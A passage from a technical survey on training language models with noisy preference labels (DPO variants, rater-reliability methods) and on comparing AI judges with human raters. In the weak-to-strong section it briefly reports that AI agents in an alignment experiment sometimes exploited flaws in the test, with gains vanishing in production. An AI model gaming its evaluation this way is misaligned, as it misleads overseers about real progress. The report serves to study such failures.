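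score(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Here π(y) is the answer's probability under the model being trained, π₀(y) is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely.

The margin, d, is the score of the recorded winner, w, minus the score of the recorded loser, l. DPO puts the margin into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the penalty for a pair is

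L(w, l) = −log [1 / (1 + e^−d)].

Reversing the label changes the sign of d.

Each training step makes the recorded winner more likely relative to the loser. The size of the step is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^d), where d is the model's margin in favour of the recorded winner. This is the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model seems to get wrong, which is useful when the labels are right but gives wrong labels extra influence. If the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 3, a correct label has about 5% of the maximum effect, while a reversed label has about 95%.

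If raters mistakenly choose the worse answer on 20% of pairs and choose the better one on the rest, these opposing effects balance at a margin of log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. The model learns to prefer the better answer, but with only 80% confidence.

This balance depends on the model averaging over many similar pairs, but a large network can also memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. Nishimori and colleagues showed this by training a network to judge which of two handwritten digits was larger. The network saw each of 10,000 labelled pairs of images 100 times. With the standard penalty, its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% to 73.9% when they reversed 20% of the labels, and to 58.3% when they reversed 40%.

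### Correcting for a known error rate

Eric Mitchell proposed a simple correction in 2023, known as conservative DPO or cDPO. It treats each recorded winner as the right one with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the label error rate:

(1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w).

This is a form of label smoothing, a common way to stop models from becoming overconfident. But it adds to the uncertainty the errors already created. If 20% of labels are wrong, the true winner gets 80% of the weight when the label is right and 20% when it is wrong, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. On average, cDPO with 20% errors therefore has the same penalty as ordinary DPO with 32% errors.

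*Provably Robust DPO* proposes a different correction, called rDPO, which subtracts the penalty for the reversed label:

[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the penalty that error-free labels would have given. To see why, let a be the ordinary penalty for the correct label and b the penalty for the reversed one. The average has two parts:

Correct label, with probability 1 − ε: (1 − ε) × [(1 − ε)a − εb] / (1 − 2ε)

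Reversed label, with probability ε: ε × [(1 − ε)b − εa] / (1 − 2ε)

Sum: [(1 − ε)² − ε²]a / (1 − 2ε) = a

The terms containing b cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. Suppose the error rate is 20% and the model favours the better answer by a margin of 1. The corrected penalty is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a reversed one, compared with 0.31 and 1.31 under ordinary DPO. The average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or about 0.31, which matches the ordinary DPO penalty for a correct label.

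The corrections also change the size of each training step. If ε is the label error rate, cDPO subtracts ε from the ordinary DPO step and rDPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to it. With 20% errors, rDPO adds a third of the maximum ordinary step, however well the model already fits the label. It adds the same amount for wrong labels as for correct ones, so it relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs.

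Uniform labelling errors shrink an answer's lead without changing which answer wins, so DPO learns the right preference but too small a margin. If 88% of error-free labels would favour an answer, reversing 20% of labels at random cuts its share to 73% and its margin, measured in log-odds, from about 2 to about 1. rDPO mainly restores the larger margin. Lowering β has a roughly similar effect because it makes the model's probabilities change more for a given margin.

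Simulations by Luo and colleagues support this explanation. They knew the true preferences, so they could separate errors in scale from errors in direction, which is how much each feature of an answer matters relative to the others. With uniform reversals, rDPO reduced the overall error from 0.632 to 0.406, but the error in direction was 0.383 for both methods.

Experiments with language models have produced mixed results. The next table shows win rates on UltraFeedback. Both groups gave cDPO and rDPO the true share of reversed labels, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

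| Method | Qwen2.5, 10% reversed | 20% | 30% | Llama 3.2, none reversed | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's penalty | – | – | – | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid penalty | – | – | – | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The Qwen2.5 figures come from Luo and colleagues and the Llama 3.2 figures from Nishimori and colleagues. The two sets aren't comparable because the models faced different opponents and judges. In the Qwen2.5 tests, rDPO recovered part of the loss, while cDPO did worse than no correction. With 20% of labels reversed, cDPO's win rate was 36.6%, close to the 34.5% that ordinary DPO had with 30% reversed, as the calculation above would suggest. In the Llama 3.2 tests, neither correction helped.

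The best result for rDPO comes from the paper that proposed it. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and reversed 40% of the labels. rDPO scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO scored 0.83. However, the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores, so the data contained few close calls.

### Penalties that limit the effect of wrong labels

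The last two rows of the table show methods that don't need to know the error rate. Nishimori and colleagues use a symmetric penalty, which means that the penalties for a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant, K. If ℓ is the penalty for the correct label, the average penalty with errors is

(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(K − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ + εK.

With some penalties, such as the sigmoid penalty 1 / (1 + e^d), where d is the margin by which the model agrees with a label, uniform errors shrink the penalty and add a constant, so the same model still has the lowest penalty. Training with the sigmoid penalty also nearly ignores labels that the model strongly contradicts. If the model contradicts a label by a margin of 3, that label has about 5% of the maximum effect a label can have under ordinary DPO, whereas ordinary DPO would give it 95%.

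On the digit images, the sigmoid penalty kept accuracy at 85.6% with 20% of labels reversed, almost 12 points higher than with the standard penalty. But a symmetric penalty like this one recovers only the order of the answers, not how strongly raters prefer one to another.

ROPO's penalty combines the standard and sigmoid penalties. The full method also filters out suspicious pairs, but Nishimori and colleagues tested only the penalty. ROPO's penalty and the sigmoid penalty each beat DPO by about three points on UltraFeedback even before they reversed any labels. This may be because the original labels contained errors, or because these penalties train better models for reasons unrelated to errors.

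### Errors that depend on the content

Raters probably make more mistakes on some kinds of pairs than on others. Suppose they pick the worse answer in 60% of the pairs where it sounds more confident, and in 10% of the other pairs. If the worse answer sounds more confident in a fifth of all pairs, the overall error rate is 20%. A model trained on these labels will learn to prefer the worse answer when it sounds more confident.

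Applying rDPO would make this mistake worse. The better answer gets 40% of the votes on pairs where the worse one sounds confident. Correcting for a uniform 20% error rate lowers that share to (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 33%, so the model would favour the worse answer by two to one instead of three to two.

Luo and colleagues simulated this kind of error by linking label reversals to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The error in direction was 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO, much higher than the 0.383 they found with uniform reversals. Their own method, which evaluates each label separately, had the lowest error of those tested, at 0.566. Training on the correct labels would have given 0.153, so even the best method removed little of the error the reversals caused.

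Pan and colleagues try to handle labeling errors by comparing each label with the labels of answers that have similar meanings. Their method, SelectiveRM, leaves out a set share of the labels, choosing those that fit worst. When they reversed some training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the reward model's average squared error was 0.089 with standard training and 0.057 with SelectiveRM.

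Using a larger model was less effective than changing the training method. Standard training had an error of 0.078 with a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, while SelectiveRM had an error of 0.066 with the 7-billion-parameter version. But comparing each label with the labels on similar answers can't reveal a mistake that raters make on all those answers, because the wrong labels would agree with one another.

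### Judging each label

The method that Luo and colleagues propose, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), tries to identify individual wrong labels. It gives each label a weight, v, between 0 and 1. If p is the model's probability that the recorded winner is better, the method takes the probability of seeing that label to be

vp + (1 − v)(1 − p).

A weight of 1 trusts the label, as ordinary DPO does. A weight of 0.5 ignores it, and a weight of 0 reverses it.

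RW-DPO first trains the model with ordinary DPO, then compares each label with the model's own preference. It keeps the label's weight at 1 if the two match or conflict only mildly, and lowers the weight if they conflict strongly. It trains the model again with the new weights and repeats the process.

In the Qwen2.5 tests, a model trained by RW-DPO with some labels reversed did better than the same model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Its win rate was 53.4% with 10% of labels reversed, 53.7% with 20% and 55.1% with 30%.

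It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from finding wrong labels. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. The researchers had reversed at most half of the labels it marked as suspicious. Another method, PLC-DPO, mixes each label with its opposite, and its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than random corrections would. Yet PLC-DPO's average win rate was 54.0%, compared with 54.1% for RW-DPO.

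Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers reversed no labels. They may work partly by stopping the model from fitting some labels too closely. But softening every label equally doesn't have the same benefit, since cDPO does that and performed worse than DPO.

### What a single label can reveal

Any method is limited in how well it can detect a wrong label from one judgment. Suppose a developer knows that answer A is better than answer B by a margin of d. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an ordinary judgment still favours B with probability 1 / (1 + e^d), and a reversed judgment favours B with probability e^d / (1 + e^d).

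If ordinary and reversed judgments are equally common, the best rule is to treat every vote for B as reversed and every vote for A as ordinary. Luo and colleagues show that even this rule misjudges a label with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The probability is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. A method that estimates the margin from the same labels can't do better than one that is given the true margin.

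Real datasets probably contain far fewer reversed labels than ordinary ones, so a suspicious vote is harder to interpret. If 10% of labels are reversed, a vote for B at a margin of 1 in A's favour has only a 23% chance of being reversed, and is more likely to be an ordinary judgment on a close pair. The margin must exceed log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, before a vote for B is more likely to be reversed than ordinary. At that margin, 90% of ordinary judgments would favour A.

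Finding every reversed label is harder still. Luo and colleagues prove that it requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is about 9.9 for 20,000 pairs. At that margin, an ordinary judgment would favour the worse answer only about once in 20,000 judgments. Raters who agree on 60% to 80% of pairs are clearly judging many pairs with much smaller margins.

### Judging each rater

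A label is easier to assess when the developer knows who gave it and how reliable that person is. RE-PO adapts Dawid and Skene's method to chatbot training. It estimates the probability that each rater's labels are correct, which it calls the rater's reliability, η. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, then the probability that the label is correct is

pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

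Suppose the model assigns a 20% probability to the recorded winner being better. The label then has a 69% chance of being correct if the rater's reliability is 90%, but only a 27% chance if it is 60%. RE-PO uses this probability to divide the label's weight between the two answers. It then updates the rater's reliability to the average of these probabilities across all of that person's labels.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, with labels from 227 people. They measured win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a win rate of 36.7% with DPO and 41.1% with RE-PO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate of 28.8% with DPO and 31.8% with RE-PO.

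The largest gain in length-adjusted win rate came from UltraFeedback-based data that didn't identify raters, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one source. Mistral's win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. With other settings for starting reliability or update speed, it was between 30.1% and 33.4%, which is still better than DPO but by a smaller margin.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimisation, also builds on Dawid and Skene's method. For each pair, it infers whether the true answer is most likely A, B or a tie, and drops the pair if it is a tie. It also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

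When trained on MultiPref, Llama 3 had a length-adjusted win rate of 38.3% with Huang and colleagues' method, compared with 35.6% with DPO. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 50.8% to 52.0%, but the win rate on a harder test, Arena-Hard, fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The method also improved most results on HelpSteer2. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list instead, and the "reliability" of a position may combine several people's.

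### Improving the labels

A developer can also collect better labels, for example by asking several people about each pair. But when errors are random, it can be cheaper to collect one judgment on each of many new pairs. In the earlier example with a 16% error rate, a developer needed about 22,000 single judgments to match 10,000 error-free ones. With three raters per pair, the developer would need about 13,400 pairs, for a total of about 40,000 judgments.

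Asking several people to judge the same pair makes more sense if new pairs are expensive or if the model is likely to memorise individual labels. It also provides information that single judgments can't, such as which pairs divide people and which raters often disagree with the others.

Filtering helps only if it can identify the labels that are more likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues removed pairs in which the two answers had similar scores. This didn't help when they had reversed labels at the same rate across all pairs, because the remaining pairs contained the same proportion of errors. It did help when errors were more common on pairs with similar scores, even though the best threshold removed over half of the data. But their filter used scores from the same judge that defined the correct labels, so a developer, who wouldn't have those scores, would probably benefit less.

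Clear written criteria can help raters make fewer mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, most of them labeled by AI models, and kept 26 million. People checked a small portion by hand. Each pair came with a description of the task, the qualities of a good answer and guidelines for choosing between the two answers. Raters had to check facts with a search engine. They could consult AI models but had to make the final decision themselves.

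Liu and colleagues tested each part of this process on comparable sets of pairs. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| How people checked the pairs | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| They saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| They also had a description of the task and written criteria | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| They also followed the full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

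The full procedure produced the largest improvement. Fact-checking can correct errors that most raters would otherwise share, while larger panels and the corrections for uniform errors cannot. In a separate test, having AI models check the pairs without human examples raised the score by only 0.1, and adding examples that people had checked raised it by another 0.9.

The researchers also added discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed. Their best model's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because most of those labels probably came from AI models.

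### When the "error" is a minority taste

Like Dawid and Skene's method, these newer methods can wrongly treat an unusual preference as an error. RE-PO assumes that each pair has one correct preference, and SelectiveRM leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar answers. Huang and colleagues' method infers one preference for each pair, although they say it isn't meant to impose a single objectively correct answer.

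RE-PO may assign a low reliability to a rater who consistently prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones, because their choices often contradict the model. If that estimate falls to 50% and the model is 95% confident that the long answer is better, RE-PO would calculate only a 5% chance that the rater's vote for the short answer is correct, and would count 95% of that vote as support for the long answer.

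Huang and colleagues' method is less likely to reverse someone's vote, but it discards many of the pairs that divide people. Simple averaging classified 12% of the pairs in each dataset as ties, while their method classified 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. They describe the extra ties as ambiguous or noisy, but Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement in both datasets to individual preferences.

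On AlpacaEval 2, one AI judge decides which answer is better, so a model's win rate can rise while the model becomes less useful to people who would choose differently. A low reliability score also may not mean that a rater is unreliable. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate.

Developers could check by measuring the discounted raters' self-agreement. If it is high, reversing their labels would probably misrepresent what they want.

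## Models as judges, compared with the raters they learned from

Some AI models do a rater's job, such as grading essays or choosing the better of two posters, and developers use their judgments to train or test other models. Comparing these AI judges with human raters tests two versions of the ceiling claim. The first is that a model can't agree with individual raters more often than those raters agree with each other. The second is that a model can't match a panel's consensus better than a typical rater does.

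Published comparisons often mix up agreement with the majority and agreement between individual raters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI model judging pairs of arguments matched the majority of human raters 72% of the time, while two raters matched each other only 56% of the time. A fairer comparison is with the average share of raters who voted with the majority, 65.2%, although this slightly favours the raters because the majority includes their own votes. The model still did better, but the reported statistics imply only about 50 pairs, too few to be confident about a seven-point difference.

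### Essay scoring

Essay scoring allows a more exact comparison. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) calculates how closely two hypothetical models would match a panel's average score, one that is perfect and one that makes errors as large as a human rater's.

Suppose a rater gives an essay the score T + e. T is the essay's true score, meaning the average it would get from all possible raters, and e is this rater's error. Errors average zero and are unrelated to T and to each other. The reliability of one rater, ρ₁, is the share of the variance in that rater's scores that comes from T:

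ρ₁ = var(T) / [var(T) + var(e)].

Two raters' scores have only T in common, so ρ₁ is also the correlation between them. Averaging n raters divides the error variance by n, so the panel's mean score has a higher reliability:

ρ = nρ₁ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ₁].

A perfect model gives every essay its true score. Its covariance with the panel's mean is var(T), because the errors are unrelated to T. The panel's mean has a variance of var(T) / ρ, so the correlation is

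var(T) / √[var(T) × var(T) / ρ] = √ρ.

A model that is only as accurate as one rater gives T plus an error of its own. The covariance is still var(T), but the variance of the model's scores rises to var(T) / ρ₁, which lowers the correlation to

√(ρ₁ρ).

If two raters correlate at 0.5, their average has a reliability of 0.67. A perfect model would correlate with that average at 0.82, and a model as good as one rater would correlate with it at 0.58. The perfect model would correlate with either rater alone at √0.5, or 0.71. Both of the perfect model's correlations would be higher than the 0.5 between the raters.

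Researchers in this field usually report quadratic weighted kappa, which is close to the correlation when two sets of scores have the same mean and spread. Uto checked the formulas with simulated essays scored from 0 to 10. When the raters' errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the kappa between raters was 0.48. The kappa between the true scores and the raters' average was 0.80, close to the predicted 0.81.

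The table shows the results of applying the formulas to two collections of real essays. ELLIPSE contains essays by English learners. Two raters from a pool of 26 scored each essay on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. ASAP contains English essays on eight set questions, also with two raters per essay.

| Average weighted kappa | ELLIPSE | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 0.501 | 0.754 |
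| Uto's own model | 0.538 | 0.752 |
| A model as good as one rater | 0.577 | 0.805 |
| Best model | 0.685 | 0.817 |
| A perfect model | 0.816 | 0.926 |

The best models did better than the one-rater standard on both collections, but neither comparison is exact. The best ELLIPSE model, MTAA, was trained and tested on a different split of the essays. The best ASAP model, NPCR, apparently used the official scores, which for some questions are the higher or lower of the two raters' scores instead of the average.

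Only Uto's own model has a strictly comparable test. It uses BERT, a language model from 2018, and on average it fell short of the one-rater standard on both collections, though it beat that standard on three of the eight ASAP questions. Part of the shortfall on ELLIPSE comes from the choice of measure. The model's correlation with the raters' average was 0.571, almost the same as the one-rater standard of 0.577. Its kappa was lower, probably because models trained to minimise squared error avoid extreme scores.

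These correlations also show how well the models would match a single rater. On ELLIPSE, a model's correlation with one rater is about 13% lower than its correlation with the mean of two. MTAA's correlation of 0.717 therefore corresponds to about 0.62 with one rater, well above the 0.50 between two raters. For Uto's own model, the correlation with one rater would be 0.49, about the same as between two raters.

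Disagreement among raters doesn't explain these models' scores, which are all well below what the formulas predict for a perfect model. But the formulas assume that raters make independent errors. If raters share a bias, a model that gives the true score will match them less closely than the formulas predict.

### Graphic design

Designers often disagree about AI-made posters and logos. Zhu and colleagues had two groups of five professional designers rank the output of four image generators. Between them, the groups used nine criteria, including mood, colour harmony and typography, with 80 requests for each criterion. On average, two designers put a pair of images in the same order about 58% of the time. For comparison, the researchers analysed sushi and film rankings in the same way, and found that two people agreed about 57% of the time on types of sushi and about 61% on films.

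To test whether the designers belonged to factions, the researchers looked for cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Random rankings would produce at least one cycle for 21% of requests. The designers' rankings did so for 6% to 15% of requests, depending on the criterion, and the researchers concluded that there were no factions.

But the test can't rule out that the designers are split into two camps. If three of the five share one ranking and the other two share a different one, the majority always follows the first ranking, so there is no cycle. In the group that judged aesthetics, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria. That designer may have been careless or had a consistent minority taste.

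Nine existing models did little or no better than guessing when predicting which image the majority preferred. They scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, and guessing would score 50%. The best was HPSv2.1, which was trained on over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-made images, mostly in a photographic style.

Six of the nine were general-purpose models that can read images, and their choices often depended on the images' positions. On 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model, they chose the same side again when the researchers swapped the images. On the remaining pairs, they matched the majority 55% to 66% of the time. The researchers tested only open-weight models, the largest with about 33 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

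Zhu and colleagues then trained a small network on the designers' own rankings, and it matched the majority on 61.1% of pairs. They compare this with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, which would leave the network 13 points behind a designer. But that figure counts each designer's own vote, which is why coin tosses would score 68.75% on the same measure. (The paper gives 62.5% for random raters, which doesn't match the odds in its own appendix.)

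A better measure compares each designer's vote with the majority of the other four. In a 4–1 vote, the four designers in the majority match and the fifth doesn't. In a 3–2 vote, each designer in the majority is compared with four others who split 2–2, which counts as half a match. Each designer in the minority disagrees with three of the other four, so neither matches.

| Vote among five designers | Share of pairs | How often one designer matches the other four |
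|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 60.2% |

People choosing at random would score 50% on this measure, as they should. The designers' 60.2% is still not quite comparable with the network's 61.1%, because the network had to match the majority of five people and each designer the majority of the other four. The vote splits imply that a sixth designer would match the majority of all five on 61% to 62% of pairs.

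The network therefore does about as well as one designer, and these results don't show that it does better. The 61.1% may also overstate its performance, because it is the best score among several versions that the researchers compared on the same data. If these designers are typical of the profession, the same vote splits imply that a perfect model would match the majority on roughly 70% to 81% of pairs. A model could then do considerably better than a single designer, even though two designers agree only 58% of the time.

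The network also seems to make different mistakes than a designer would. Its accuracy was 65% on unanimous pairs and 60% on pairs that split the panel 3–2. A designer from outside the panel would probably find the unanimous pairs much easier than the split ones.

### Models that outperform their teachers

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after replacing half of the labels with wrong ones. Its error rate on new images was 2.29%, compared with 1.01% for a network that learned from correct labels. When 80% of the labels were wrong, the error rate was 8.23%. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, so the correct label was still the most common one for images of each digit. They write that a teacher's accuracy doesn't limit a network "provided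 the teacher's errors are random".

The researchers also studied photographs of the eye, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for damage from diabetes. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time. A doctor who saw an image again repeated the original grade 70.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement was random error.

Guan and colleagues trained a network to predict what each doctor would say, rather than the doctors' average opinion. They then learned how much weight to give each prediction. Three retina specialists graded the test images and discussed disagreements until they agreed. Measured against their grades, the new method reduced the error rate from 23.8% to 20.6%.

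The network was therefore right about 79% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the doctors were right, but they agreed with each other 55.4% of the time. By the square-root rule described earlier, they can't have been right more than about 74% of the time on average. The doctors and the network graded different images, so this is only suggestive evidence that the network was more accurate than the average doctor who trained it.

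In weak-to-strong training, the teacher is itself an AI model. A small model learns from human labels and then labels new data for a larger one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) credits Burns and colleagues with introducing the approach in 2023. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

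(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it learns directly from the human labels. For example, if the teacher is right on 60% of pairs and the ceiling is 70%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered half the gap.

Results on human preferences have been mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment on chat preferences with a teacher model of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

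It is unclear how widely the agents' solution applies. Anthropic reported that the agents sometimes exploited flaws in the test in ways its researchers hadn't expected. The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the gains also vanished in production. Even closing the full performance gap would show only that a student model can do as well with a weak teacher's labels as with human ones, not that it judges better than people do.

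### Creative writing

Creative writing is a harder test because it often contains no factual errors to find. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of poems, stories, speeches and other texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with obvious mistakes and pairs with large differences in length. Three trained raters scored each text for creativity and style, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two raters preferred the same text.

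| Type of model | Models tested | Average accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| General-purpose models asked to choose | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 3 | About 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

The paper's abstract reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason first, but that was one model's score on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general-purpose models either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%. The results table may also contain a mistake, because two reward models have identical English scores for every genre.

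If disagreement among the raters had made these pairs unpredictable, no model could have reached 81.8%. The labels therefore contained a pattern that most of the models missed. However, the paper doesn't appear to report how often a single rater would have chosen the preferred text, so it's unclear whether the best model did better than a rater. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

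*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) used more recent judges, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The AI judges and three volunteers scored 100 AI-written stories on five qualities. The volunteers agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.04 and 0.23. The AI scores nevertheless correlated with the volunteers' average at 0.44 to 0.63.

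Treating alpha as the reliability of one rater in Uto's formulas gives a rough idea of how good those correlations are.

| Quality | Alpha among raters | As good as one rater | AI judges | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Craft | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Genre effectiveness | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Characterisation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
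| Originality | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The AI judges scored well above the one-rater standard on all five qualities. On characterisation and originality they also beat the "perfect" model, which should be impossible, so the reliability estimates must be too low or too imprecise. One likely reason is that alpha counts a strict rater's lower scores as disagreement, although strictness alone doesn't change a correlation. But for a single rater to match the AI judges on craft, the true reliability of the craft ratings would have to be about 0.51, more than twice the alpha of 0.23.

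A second, smaller test gave a less favourable result. An AI judge and one person each compared 30 pairs of stories. They agreed on which story was better written only 40% of the time, with ties allowed, and on which followed the instructions better 63% of the time. A test this small, with only one human rater, can't show whether the judge or the rater was at fault. A judge that predicted a panel's opinion well could still often disagree with one erratic person.

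### AI judges against independent panels

The best way to compare a model with people is to have both predict the verdict of a separate panel. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, did this with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Twenty people judged whether each of 8,000 comments contained a personal attack. The researchers repeatedly chose ten of the twenty at random as the panel, and used some of the others to predict its verdict.

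| Who predicted the panel of ten | Correlation with the share who saw an attack | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.54 | 0.885 |
| Three people | 0.65 | 0.955 |
| The model | 0.66 | 0.972 |
| Five people | 0.68 | 0.971 |
| Ten people | 0.71 | 0.985 |

The model was a simple logistic regression that used only short strings of characters, yet it was more useful than three people combined. It was trained on comments that had each received ten votes. Models also did better when trained on the share of people who considered a comment an attack than when trained on the majority verdict alone.

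General-purpose models can sometimes predict the average rating better than a single rater can, without training on the raters' votes. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and eight research assistants scored statements from online debates on four qualities, including novelty. The study compared each assistant's scores with the average of the others' scores. GPT-4 was closer to that average than individual assistants were, but groups of three assistants were closer than GPT-4 on all four qualities. The study used only 30 statements, so the exact size of a group that matches GPT-4 is uncertain.

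When a question is clear enough for people to agree, a model has less room to outperform them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot replies broke a specified rule. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The figure for people is based on only 90 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

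*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It covered six models and ten datasets and found that models sometimes could. Closed models such as GPT-4o did best.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people rate different items. For each item, it draws several human ratings and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the mixed panel agrees at least about as well as the all-human panel. Models passed in about half the cases, depending mainly on the task. A model that passes can adequately substitute for one rater on that task, but it isn't necessarily better than one.

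### Why matching the consensus can mean copying its biases

A model can match a panel better than any single rater does because it has learned errors that the raters share. Suppose that essay length is unrelated to quality, and that 40% of the variance in raters' scores comes from the quality of the essays, 10% from a shared preference for long essays, and 50% from each rater's own errors. Two raters' scores would then correlate at 0.5, the same as if quality accounted for half of the variance and the raters had no shared preference for length.

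Averaging two raters halves the variance from their individual errors to 25%, leaving a total of 75%. A model that judged only quality would correlate with that average at √(0.40 / 0.75), or 0.73. A model that had also learned the raters' preference for length would correlate at √(0.50 / 0.75), or 0.82. A developer who chose the model that best matched the panel would therefore pick the biased one. Adding raters wouldn't help, because even with an unlimited panel the correlations would be 0.89 for the unbiased model and 1 for the biased one.

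AI judges can also agree with each other more than people do without matching people's judgments. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI judges and three people assess AI-written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When rating how comprehensive the reasoning was, the AI judges agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.41) than the people did (0.09). Yet each AI judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average score. The paper concludes that the AI judges followed a shared pattern more than they followed human judgment.

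Those low correlations are weaker evidence against the AI judges than they seem. When alpha is 0.09, Uto's formulas imply that even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.48 with the average of three people's ratings. A judge as good as one of those people would correlate at about 0.14, so the AI judges may have predicted that average better than another person would have. The people disagreed too much for their average to show which of the AI judges, if any, assessed the reasoning well.

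*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that closer agreement with a majority vote doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because the vote can override a defensible minority interpretation. The paper measured how closely AI models agreed with people who classified texts. Replacing the individual human labels with their majority vote raised agreement (alpha) by 0.08 on average, although the models' answers hadn't changed.

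*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed with each other more closely than three human examiners did when marking Thai bar exam essays. Most of the difference came from one examiner, A, who read part of the marking scheme differently. Without A, the other two examiners had an alpha of 0.76, within the range of 0.73 to 0.80 for pairs of AI judges. The researchers then tested 26 AI judges, and none adopted A's reading. The regulations don't address the disputed point, so the models' agreement with the other two examiners doesn't show that A was wrong.

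## Whether raters prefer AI writing to expert writing

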